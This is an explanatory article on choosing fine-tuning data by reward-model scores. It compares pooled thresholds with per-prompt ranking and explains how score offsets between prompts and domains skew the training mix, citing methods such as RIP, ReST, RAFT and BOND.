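# Selecting fine-tuning data by reward score when scores vary by domain

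## How reward scores are used to choose fine-tuning data

Language model developers often choose fine-tuning data by collecting many candidate responses to many requests, scoring them with a reward model, and training on the highest-scoring ones. This method adds little to what ordinary training already requires. However, scores can run higher for some kinds of task than for others, so selecting the highest-scoring responses also determines how much mathematics, code or creative writing goes into the training set, often without anyone having chosen those proportions.

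Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage that uses a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt (a user's request and any earlier conversation) with a response, and training raises the probability that the model will produce that response to that prompt. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers usually leave the prompt's text out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. The choice of prompts still matters a good deal. If four in five examples are coding problems, roughly four fifths of the corrections to the model's weights come from coding problems, and more if the coding answers are long.

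A reward model gives a response to a prompt a number meant to predict how good people would find it. Developers usually build one by adding a final layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single number at the end of the response, and they train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe using reward models to provide the training signal in reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several answers when a user asks a question, and to select examples for further fine-tuning. A language model instructed to grade answers, or an automatic correctness check such as a set of unit tests, can also provide the scores for selecting examples.

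### Sampling, scoring, selecting

The procedure is usually called rejection sampling. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. It has no canonical implementation, but the main steps are stable. The developer first assembles prompts. Reusing those from an earlier round of fine-tuning is easiest, but risks some overfitting. The current model then writes several responses to each prompt. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more, since choosing from only a few is noisy, and a sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) between 0.7 and 1.0, so that the responses differ enough to be worth comparing. The scorer assigns a score to every prompt-response pair, and the scored pairs form the pool. A selection rule decides which pairs to keep, and the developer fine-tunes the model that wrote the responses on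 those pairs, using the same loss as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Some developers repeat the cycle, using the newly trained model to write the next batch of responses for the scorer to filter.

The name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. When statisticians can't sample directly from a complicated distribution, they sample from a simpler one and discard the draws that fail a test. Here the simpler distribution is the current model's output, the complicated one is "high-quality responses", and the scorer applies the test. The analogy is loose because the statistical test is derived from a known target, which guarantees that the remaining draws have exactly the right distribution. A reward threshold doesn't guarantee this, and in particular it doesn't specify the right mix of prompts.

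Best-of-n is the same procedure without the training. The model samples n responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Every request therefore takes n responses' worth of computation. Best-of-n distillation moves that computation into training, where the developer trains the model so that a single response is about as good as the best of n. The simplest way to attempt this is to fine-tune on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Lambert distinguishes two senses of "distillation" in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. Strictly, it means training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token, but developers also use the word loosely for any training of a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Rejection sampling combines easily with the loose kind, since the responses in the pool can come from a teacher.

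*Marathoner* (2026), a project on long-running AI agents, had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks inside each of three agent programs. A run earned a reward of 1 if it passed every unit test and 0 otherwise, and the 40,820 runs that passed became training data for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. If Kimi K3 made one run per task in each program, the retention rate (the fraction of the pool that selection keeps) was about 26%. *GLM-5* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a specialist in making presentation slides, then reused the reward functions to filter fine-tuning data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. It drew four reasoning attempts per query and required each answer to reach a threshold that differed by type of task.

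Selecting data with a pass-or-fail check also changes the mix of tasks, because hard tasks yield fewer passes. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents and notes that the failed runs it discards are a large portion of all runs on hard tasks. The paper's alternative keeps those runs and trains only on the steps that a critic model does not mark as wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, training only on successful runs raised the rate of solved problems by 2.4%, and the step-by-step method raised it by 3.7%. The discarded runs therefore contained useful training data, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of harder tasks from that of having more data.

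Balancing the prompts before filtering does not ensure that the selected data are balanced. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* takes its queries from a corpus with a balanced spread of skills and argues that the filtered data inherit that breadth. The filtered data may cover the same range of skills, but they keep the same proportions only if the different skills pass the filter at similar rates.

### Two rules on one set of scores

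Lambert illustrates the choice of selection rule with five prompts and four responses to each. The last two columns here show the five examples each rule keeps.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
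| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Per-prompt ranking compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. In its simplest form, it keeps the best response to each prompt, so every prompt stays in the training set. A pooled threshold applies one cut-off, or one top percentage, to all the responses together. In this small matrix of twenty scores, the top 25% is the five highest. Four of those five responses are also selected by per-prompt ranking, but the pooled rule replaces the best response to prompt 5, which scores 0.6, with the second-best response to prompt 3, which scores 0.7. This raises the training set's average score from 0.76 to 0.78 but leaves out prompt 5.

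In the lecture version of the example, Lambert says that the pooled rule optimizes for absolute quality but "can bias toward easy prompts". The first claim depends on scores being comparable across prompts, so that a 0.7 on prompt 3 means a better answer than a 0.6 on prompt 5. The second depends on high-scoring prompts being the easy ones. Either assumption may hold for a given scorer, but the matrix cannot show whether it does.

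The two rules coincide when there is only one prompt, so best-of-n never raises the issue. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a bound on how far best-of-n can move the distribution of responses from the model's own. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 0.64 for n = 4. Keeping one winner per prompt therefore changes the responses in the training data by a limited amount and leaves the mix of prompts as it was. A pooled threshold also changes the mix of prompts, and the bound does not cover that change.

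### What training on comparisons leaves open

Whether a 0.7 on one prompt beats a 0.6 on another depends on how the reward model learned its scale. Most reward models learn from comparisons, through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as eʳ, the probability becomes σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a reward model the two items are responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, with y₁ the one that the human judge preferred. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as it can, which amounts to minimizing the average of

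−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The predicted probability that people prefer y₁ is then σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are 12 and 11, the probability and the loss are the same. More generally, let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to both scores:

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

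Adding any prompt offset c(x), an amount that depends only on the prompt x, to a reward model's scores does not change how well the model fits the human judgements. Each comparison in the training data is between two responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. No number of these comparisons can therefore determine the offset.

These equivalent models can select different data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that a prompt offset does not change any within-prompt ranking or best-of-n choice, but it can change which responses survive a pooled selection. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for prompt 5 in Lambert's matrix, for example, raises them to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. Per-prompt ranking still keeps the fourth response, but the top five overall now include two responses to prompt 5, only one to prompt 3, and none to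 prompt 1. Benchmarks such as RewardBench would give both versions of the scorer the same mark, because they test only whether a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt the way people do.

Eisenstein and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own offsets. They added a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores, which pulls each pair's average toward zero. This sets the level of the scores only by convention, since the average for two excellent responses to one prompt is pulled toward the same value as the average for two poor responses to another. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have this problem, because their loss penalizes any shift away from the ratings.

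The levels a reward model learns can be meaningful even though the comparisons it is trained on don't determine them. The network computes the levels for all prompts with one set of weights, so it cannot easily produce thousands of unrelated offsets. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the levels follow a pattern. They took 4,000 prompts from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the reward for each prompt. Then they fitted a simple linear model to predict this average from a numerical summary of the prompt's text alone. If the offsets were arbitrary, such a model could not predict them for new prompts. On held-out prompts, with one of their three reward models as the scorer, the predictions explained between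 46% and 59% of the variation, depending on which language model had written the responses.

It is less clear why this happens. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they label speculation. One is that preference datasets tend to have many prompts with few responses each, which may push a reward model toward a single scale that carries over between prompts. The other is that some responses, such as refusals, score low whatever the prompt, and so give different prompts a common reference point. A predictable level may also not be valid, since an offset that simply followed the topic of the prompt would be predictable too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did find some direct evidence in favor of the raw levels, which carried useful information about human ratings on HelpSteer, a set of rated responses.

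### From a gap in scores to a skewed mix

A domain is a kind of task, such as mathematics or creative writing, and a modest difference in scores between domains can have a large effect on a training set. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of responses from two domains, A and B. Scores in each domain follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 1 in A and 0 in B. The two curves overlap heavily, and a random response from B outscores one from A about one time in four.

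Keeping the top 30% of the whole pool puts the cut-off at a score of about 1.09, just above A's average and well above B's. About 46% of A's responses score above it, compared with about 14% of B's, so domain A, which made up half the pool, supplies about 77% of the training data. Such a change in the mix of domains, lengths or difficulty levels is called selection skew.

| Average score (A, B) | Standard deviation (A, B) | Share of pool kept | Cut-off | Retention in A | Retention in B | A's share of the training data |
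|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 30% | 1.09 | 46% | 14% | 77% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 10% | 1.94 | 17% | 3% | 87% |
| 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 30% | 0.71 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 10% | 1.90 | 17% | 3% | 86% |

In this example, raising the cut-off to get better data also makes the mix narrower. When the developer keeps only the top 10%, A's share rises to about 87%, and at the top 1% it would be about 95%. This happens because the ratio of A responses to B responses at any score s is e^(s − 1/2), which grows as s rises. The ratio is about 1.8 at the first cut-off and 4.2 at the top-10% cut-off.

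In the lower half of the table, both domains average 0, but A's scores are spread twice as widely. If half the pool is kept, the domains contribute equally. If only the top 10% is kept, A supplies about 86%, nearly the same as when its average was a full point higher, because almost all the extreme scores, high and low, come from A. Comparing average scores would not reveal this imbalance. Centering, which subtracts each domain's average from its scores, would change nothing here, but quantile normalization, which replaces each score with its rank position within its domain, would restore the even split.

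The percentages are illustrative because real scores do not follow neat bell curves. At the 30% cut-off, a response from A is selected if it beats 54% of its own domain, while a response from B has to beat 86% of its own. This skew is appropriate if the one-point gap reflects better answers in A. If the gap is instead a prompt offset common to everything in A, the developer has kept middling responses from A and discarded good ones from B. Ranking responses within each prompt and keeping the same number per prompt would hold the mix at half and half in either case, which protects B from a bad offset but also ignores any real difference in quality.

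People defend four ways of selecting data: applying one threshold to the whole pool, ranking responses within each prompt, adjusting scores by domain or length before pooling them, and drawing more samples on hard prompts to get responses worth keeping from them too. They disagree about whether score gaps between prompts reflect quality, whether changing the mix of data weakens the trained model, and whether repeated rounds of selection make that mix more skewed.

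## The case for one threshold across all prompts

The first argument for a pooled threshold is that it can exclude responses to bad prompts. WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, contains hundreds of requests that consist only of film dialogue. Others are passages of fiction that the user may have wanted the model to continue, summarize or edit. If a model writes 64 responses to one of these prompts, even the highest-scoring one will be a guess at what the user wanted. Per-prompt ranking puts that guess in the training set alongside the best answer to a clear question, whereas a pooled threshold leaves it out if it scores below the cut-off.

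Clear prompts can cause the same trouble when they are too hard. If the model cannot solve a problem, its highest-scoring attempt may just be its most convincing wrong answer. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a project on models that act in the physical world, samples several responses to each prompt and excludes the prompts on which every response fails. The stated reasons are that these tasks are far beyond the model's ability early in training and that the failed attempts would contaminate the data. *EmbodiedMind* also limits the number of prompts on which every response succeeds, which a pooled threshold would not do.

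A score threshold removes unclear prompts only if responses to them score lower than responses to clear prompts. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) used a language model to grade every prompt in Tulu and SmolTalk, two large open fine-tuning datasets. The model rated about 10% of prompts poor or very poor, usually because they lacked context or gave unclear instructions. In single-turn conversations, responses to better prompts generally had substantially higher reward scores. In longer conversations, responses often scored well even when the opening request was poor, because users tended to clarify it later.

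### Using responses to find bad prompts

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, tested whether response scores can identify prompts that are not worth training on. They had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts and scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring response "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected". They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

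Their filter, RIP, keeps a prompt only if it meets three conditions, each with its cut-off at the median for the whole set:

- The rejected response has a high score.
- The rejected response is long.
- The gap in score between the chosen and rejected responses is small.

The reasoning is that a vague prompt doesn't specify what response is wanted, so the model's responses vary widely and the worst are very poor. If the three conditions were independent and each removed half the prompts, about 2,500 would remain. Instead, 4,538 remained, so the conditions tend to select the same prompts.

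| Model and prompt set | Filter | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | none | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | judge reads prompt | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | none | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |
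| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | none | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

All three benchmarks use a language model to grade answers to varied user requests, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for length. RIP beat training on the full set every time, with less than half of the WildChat prompts and exactly half of the HelpSteer2 prompts. The second row is a control in which a much larger model, Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct, judged whether each prompt was useful. This method kept about as many prompts as RIP but gave worse results on all three benchmarks, so RIP's advantage did not come simply from training on a smaller set.

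That comparison also bears on the objection that a developer could remove bad prompts directly and then rank within each prompt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a filter for its training tasks. A judge reads the prompts, the grading criteria and some example tool calls, and flags unclear or contradictory requests. Beam's judge has more information than the one Yu and colleagues used, so it may find bad prompts more reliably.

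RIP supports the bad-prompt argument better than it supports a pooled reward threshold. Of its three filtering conditions, only the one on the rejected response's score depends on how scores compare across prompts. The length condition doesn't use the reward model, and the gap condition compares two responses to the same prompt, so any prompt offset cancels. On WildChat, the score and length conditions alone kept 6,762 prompts and brought the AlpacaEval 2 result to 57.1. On HelpSteer2, where the scores came from human ratings, the best-performing version used only length, so the gain there is not evidence for filtering by score.

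Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also differs in which response is filtered. A developer normally applies the threshold to the response that will go into the training set, which is closer to the chosen response than the rejected one. Yu and colleagues tested filtering on each score separately and measured the trained model's average ArmoRM reward on held-out prompts. The average was 0.1831 without a filter, 0.1841 with the best cut-off on chosen scores, and 0.1880 with the best cut-off on rejected scores, which is nearly five times the gain. A likely explanation is that the best of 64 responses can look good even when the prompt is vague, while the worst one shows the problem.

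In DPO the rejected response is itself part of the training data, so RIP might have worked by removing very poor rejected responses, regardless of the prompt. Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping all 20,000 prompts and choosing less extreme rejected responses. This barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 result, which was 48.2, but raised Arena-Hard and WildBench by about three points each. Most of RIP's benefit therefore seems to come from dropping prompts.

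The rule about gaps is less settled. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, does the opposite and discards pairs whose scores are too close. In its tests, the trained model generally improved as the minimum gap rose to 2.0, then got worse at larger gaps. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) describes the wider findings as contradictory.

### Spending a fixed budget on the best examples

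The other argument for pooling is that it can make the best use of a limited number of training examples. Suppose a developer can train on only K examples, each example's score measures how much the model will gain from it, and these gains add up. Then the K highest-scoring examples are the best possible set, because replacing any of them with one left out cannot raise the total. Requiring one example from every prompt can only match or lower that total. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that selecting by raw pooled scores yielded better-rated responses than selecting by scores centered on each prompt, which is some evidence that scores are good enough for this argument to apply.

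In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) trained machine translation models using one threshold for all prompts, which they raised as training went on. In the Grow step, the current model writes between 25 and 1,000 translations of each sentence, depending on the dataset, and a reward model called Metric X scores them. In the Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on every translation that scores above a threshold τ, then raises τ and fine-tunes the resulting model again. Rewards were scaled from 0 to 1, and the thresholds came from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each increase leaves better but fewer examples, and because language models quickly overfit small datasets, the researchers also lowered the learning rate at each step.

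On a German-to-English dataset with 100 translations per sentence, the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100 changed as follows.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| With the model's own translations added, unfiltered | 71.9 |
| After four steps of rising thresholds | 77.8 |
| After a second Grow step and three more threshold steps | 83.1 |

Filtering therefore accounted for 5.9 of the first 6.9 points. However, these scores come from Metric X, which was also used to select the data. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated a single Grow step best, even though rewards kept rising after a second.

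Gulcehre and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that if τ is at least the model's current average reward, training on the responses that pass will raise that average. This does not always follow when the pool contains many prompts. Suppose every translation of an easy sentence scores 0.9 and every translation of a hard one scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 keeps all the easy translations and none of the hard ones. This raises the data's average score, but the model learns nothing new because it already writes these same translations for the easy sentences. A threshold teaches the model to write better responses only on prompts where some responses pass and others fail.

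ReST also acknowledges that one threshold may leave harder sentences with no training data. Keeping the top percentage of translations for each sentence instead gave generally similar results. ReST is therefore good evidence for strict filtering by reward, but not for using one threshold across all prompts. Each experiment also involved a single language pair, so a common threshold could not distort the mix of tasks.

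Strict filtering has sometimes failed to help even within one kind of task. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compared two ways of using the same scores on 357,300 training samples for an image generator. Training on only the 57.1% of samples that scored at least 0.5, weighted equally, did worse on every benchmark than training on all the samples with more weight on the higher-scoring ones. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of reward signals for coding agents, dropping whole sessions that a judge had labeled as failed or abandoned did not significantly improve results over training on everything. Discarded examples can still be useful for training, but a budget argument based on scores alone leaves out the value of any that fall outside the budget.

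### Fixed scores and fixed percentages

Within a single pool, a cut-off set as a fixed score and one set as a fixed percentage are interchangeable, because any percentage corresponds to some score. If the pool changes, a fixed score still applies the same standard to each response, so the amount of data selected can vary. A fixed percentage selects the same share of the pool, so the score a response needs can vary instead. For example, if a developer adds a large batch of high-scoring mathematics solutions, every poem needs a higher score to be selected under a fixed percentage, but not under a fixed score. A fixed percentage also selects the same share of responses when the whole pool is poor.

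A fixed threshold does not carry over well from one scorer to another. *Bagpiper* (2026), an audio model, uses a filter that keeps samples averaging above 3 on five criteria. The filter kept 75% of the pool with one language model as the judge and all of it with another, because the second judge gave nearly every sample a score close to the maximum. Changing the data can affect the share kept as much as changing the scorer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold to keep 30% of one half of HelpSteer. For five of their six reward models, it kept 26% to 35% of the other half but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

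In RIP, Yu and colleagues chose cut-offs for responses written by an 8B model, then reused them for a 70B model, where they kept 44% of prompts instead of 23%. If the larger model's worst responses really were better, a fixed score should keep more prompts. Recalculating the medians for the larger model would have made the filter stricter for no good reason.

### Pooled filters in larger pipelines

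In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes selecting data both within each prompt and across the whole dataset. For each prompt from its human annotation program, Meta sampled typically 10 to 30 responses and kept the one its reward model scored highest. It then applied a quality filter to all its fine-tuning data, which was mostly model-generated. Data counted as high quality if its reward score was in the top quartile or if Llama 3 itself gave it the maximum rating. Llama 3 rated general English data on a three-point scale (covering accuracy, instruction following and tone) and code on a two-point scale (covering bugs and the user's intention).

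Meta kept an example if either filter marked it as high quality. The two filters often disagreed, and combining them found more of the good examples in an internal test set. Meta could therefore keep more than the top quartile by reward score. If the Llama-based filter selected 40% of the data, for instance, the two together would have kept between 40% and 65%. Meta could still keep a creative-writing example with a mediocre reward score if Llama rated it highly.

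Meta also labeled the data by topic and difficulty. A classifier sorted examples into broad topics such as mathematical reasoning and narrower ones such as geometry and trigonometry. Meta estimated difficulty by counting the distinct intentions in a prompt and by having Llama 3 rate it, and used the scores to favor more complex examples. When Meta removed near-duplicates, it sorted each cluster of similar conversations by quality score times difficulty score and worked down from the top. In each round of training it also adjusted the overall mix across topic, complexity and quality to improve results on a wide range of benchmarks. The report does not say whether the top quartile was taken from all the data or from each topic separately. A quartile within each topic would have kept the same share of every topic and so produced no skew between them. If Meta used a single quartile for all the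 data, its later adjustments to the mix could have repaired some of the skew.

A strict cut-off did cause a problem for code. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each response a point for correctness and a point for style, and Meta kept only those with both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta then revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored those prompts without lowering the cut-off. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, does something similar. Its sample configuration sets one reward threshold of 0.7, and a recovery step uses the judge's scores on separate qualities to rewrite responses that fall short.

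Other recent pipelines use the threshold for only part of the selection. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes dropping examples with low helpfulness and safety scores, but only from its non-reasoning data. For reasoning data, the filter checks that the final answer can be verified automatically. *RubricHub* (2026) drops every response below a common threshold and then keeps the best remaining response to each prompt. This filters out bad prompts and prevents an easy prompt from filling several places in the training set. However, part of the budget argument no longer applies, because a second excellent answer to one prompt can't replace a barely passing answer to another.

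### What has to be true of the scores and the mix

A pooled threshold works as intended only if score levels track quality from prompt to prompt. They do not have to track it perfectly. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a prompt offset, r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x). Suppose also that average quality and the offsets vary across prompts independently, following bell curves with standard deviations s and t. If one picks two prompts at random, the chance that their average scores put them in the right order of quality is

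1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = s/√(s² + t²).

When the offsets vary as much as quality does, the higher-scoring of two responses to different prompts is the better one 75% of the time. When the offsets vary twice as much as quality, the figure is still about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. Even when offsets are large, a pooled threshold can therefore use some information that per-prompt ranking discards.

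This calculation treats the offsets as random noise, so mistakes are spread evenly through the training set. If all creative-writing prompts share a low offset, the mistakes are concentrated in creative writing, which loses much of its share of the data, as domain B did in the two-domain example.

Even when the scores are accurate, the resulting mix of examples also has to be acceptable. The budget argument depends on the gains from separate examples adding up, but the ten-thousandth algebra solution probably improves a model less than the first few sonnets do. A scorer that rates each response separately cannot account for this.

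The evidence is mixed on whether selection needs to preserve the balance of tasks. RIP removed 77% of the WildChat prompts without any step to preserve that balance, and the trained model still improved in all five of WildBench's task groups. Scores rose by 1.6 points for information requests and by 4.3 to 4.9 points for creative tasks, planning and reasoning, mathematics and data analysis, and coding. Djuhera and colleagues got less even results when they selected data by quality alone. From samples of Tulu and SmolTalk with about 100,000 examples each, they kept conversations with excellent prompts and high rewards, which for single-turn conversations meant a score above the median. Llama 3.1-8B generally did better when trained on the resulting 80,000 examples than when trained on the Tulu sample, but it scored over 2% lower on instruction following and did markedly worse on code.

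## The case for ranking only within each prompt

The argument for per-prompt ranking is that reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so developers should use the scores only for such comparisons. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier write in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) that raw scores are not comparable across prompts, language models or reward functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) says training on comparisons has the advantage of avoiding "unreliable prompt-based absolute scoring".

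People who hold this view can accept that score levels may be meaningful. If a developer cannot check the levels for a given scorer, relying only on comparisons within each prompt may be safer.

### RAFT and Llama 2

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is a repeated form of rejection sampling built on these comparisons. In each round, the current model writes K responses to each prompt in a new batch, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

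The main experiments used batches of 2,048 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and a LLaMA-7B model already fine-tuned on the preferred replies. With K = 32 responses per prompt, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 1.87 for the human-preferred replies in the dataset. Drawing more responses helped, but with diminishing returns. At one temperature setting, the final reward was 2.18 for K = 8, 2.25 for K = 16 and 2.33 for K = 32.

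An earlier version of RAFT used pooled ranking, drawing one response per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring fraction of the whole batch. Dong and colleagues switched to ranking within prompts because the prompt affects the reward so much that "the comparison across different prompts is meaningless". They give this reason in a footnote and an appendix, where they also concede that pooled ranking is more sample-efficient when scores can be compared. With 2,048 responses, pooled ranking covers 2,048 prompts, whereas choosing the best of 32 for each prompt covers only 64.

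Dong and colleagues also argue that RAFT is less sensitive to the scale of the rewards than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To make PPO stable, they subtracted a constant from every score so that the starting model averaged about zero. The constant was 4.82 for one reward model and 14.4 for another, although both were trained on the same comparisons. Neither RAFT nor a pooled top percentage needs this adjustment, because subtracting one constant from every score doesn't change their order. A shift in scores affects the two selection rules differently only when it varies from prompt to prompt.

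One of their tests included such shifts. On a random fifth of prompts, they shifted all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, between −0.75 and 1, and added random noise to each response's score. RAFT still trained well, while PPO converged more slowly and reached a lower true reward. The shifts cancel within each prompt, so they could not have hurt RAFT, and the test measured only its tolerance of the random noise. The experiment did not include a pooled version of RAFT.

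Meta used the same selection rule on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes sampling K responses to each prompt from the latest model and treating the highest-scoring one as the "new gold standard" for fine-tuning. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, Meta used only this method to train against the reward model. For later versions, it followed this step with PPO. Meta sampled responses only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on that model's highest-scoring responses.

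Comparisons within a prompt also vary in reliability. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they judged one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they judged the difference negligible or were unsure. Guessing would give 50%. So if the best few of 30 responses are nearly equal, the choice among them is close to random, though a wrong choice also does little harm.

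Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate single answers on a seven-point scale and found the reward models well calibrated against those ratings. They concluded that the scores could measure individual responses, even though the models were trained on pairwise comparisons. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that scores are meaningless on their own. It does not rule out skew between domains, because a scorer can be calibrated on average while scoring mathematics too high and fiction too low.

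### How best-of-n reweights responses

We can describe best-of-n selection exactly without using the reward scale. For any response y, let its quantile p be the probability that a new response from the same model to the same prompt scores lower. A response with p = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the responses the model would write for that prompt. We assume for now that scores are continuous, so two responses never tie.

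If y is one of the n responses drawn, it wins when the other n − 1 all score lower. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability p^(n−1). Any of the n draws could have produced y, which multiplies its chance of being the winner by n. Compared with how often the model writes y in a single attempt, best-of-n therefore changes its frequency by a factor of

w(p) = n p^(n−1).

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proves this result and a more general one that allows for ties. The quantile of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of w(p) over that range is 1, so the new frequencies still add up to 1.

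Applying any increasing function g to all the scores for one prompt preserves their order: g(r(y′)) < g(r(y)) exactly when r(y′) < r(y). The same responses still score below y, so neither p nor w(p) changes. The function could add a prompt offset, double every score, or squeeze the scores between 0 and 1, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. This goes further than the usual argument from training on comparisons. Such training determines the size of the score gaps between responses to one prompt, but best-of-n uses only their order.

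With n = 4, the weight is 4p³. The median response appears half as often as before, a response at about the 63rd percentile appears as often as before, and one at the top appears four times as often. The chance that the winner falls below quantile p is p⁴, because all four responses must fall below it. This gives the following shares.

| Position among the model's responses to the prompt | Share before selection | Share after best-of-4 |
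|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 25% | 0.4% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 5.9% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 25.4% |
| Highest quarter | 25% | 68.4% |

These percentages are the same for every prompt. Suppose one prompt's scores run from 8 to 9 and another's from −3 to 5. Best-of-4 reweights both sets of responses the same way, whereas a pooled threshold of 6 would keep everything from the first prompt and nothing from the second.

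### Training a model to match the best of n

Rather than only fine-tuning on the winners, BOND trains the model toward the reweighted distribution directly, which requires an estimate of p. Sessa and colleagues obtain it by sampling k responses to the same prompt and counting:

estimated p = (number of the k responses that score no higher than y) / k.

The summarization experiments used 16 samples per prompt, which gives only a rough estimate of the quantile. When the true quantile is 0.9, the typical error is about 0.075 in either direction. For n = 4, an error of that size puts the weight anywhere from 2.2 to 3.7, when it should be 2.9. For n = 16, the range is 0.9 to 10.9, when the weight should be 3.3.

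This sensitivity is one reason Sessa and colleagues prefer to repeat the procedure with a small n. After one round of best-of-2, the chance that a response falls below the original quantile p is p². A second round squares this again, giving p⁴, the same as best-of-4 on the original model. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) treat RAFT and BOND as cases of this repeated best-of-n. They point out that BOND still takes a lot of compute to train because it draws several samples in every round.

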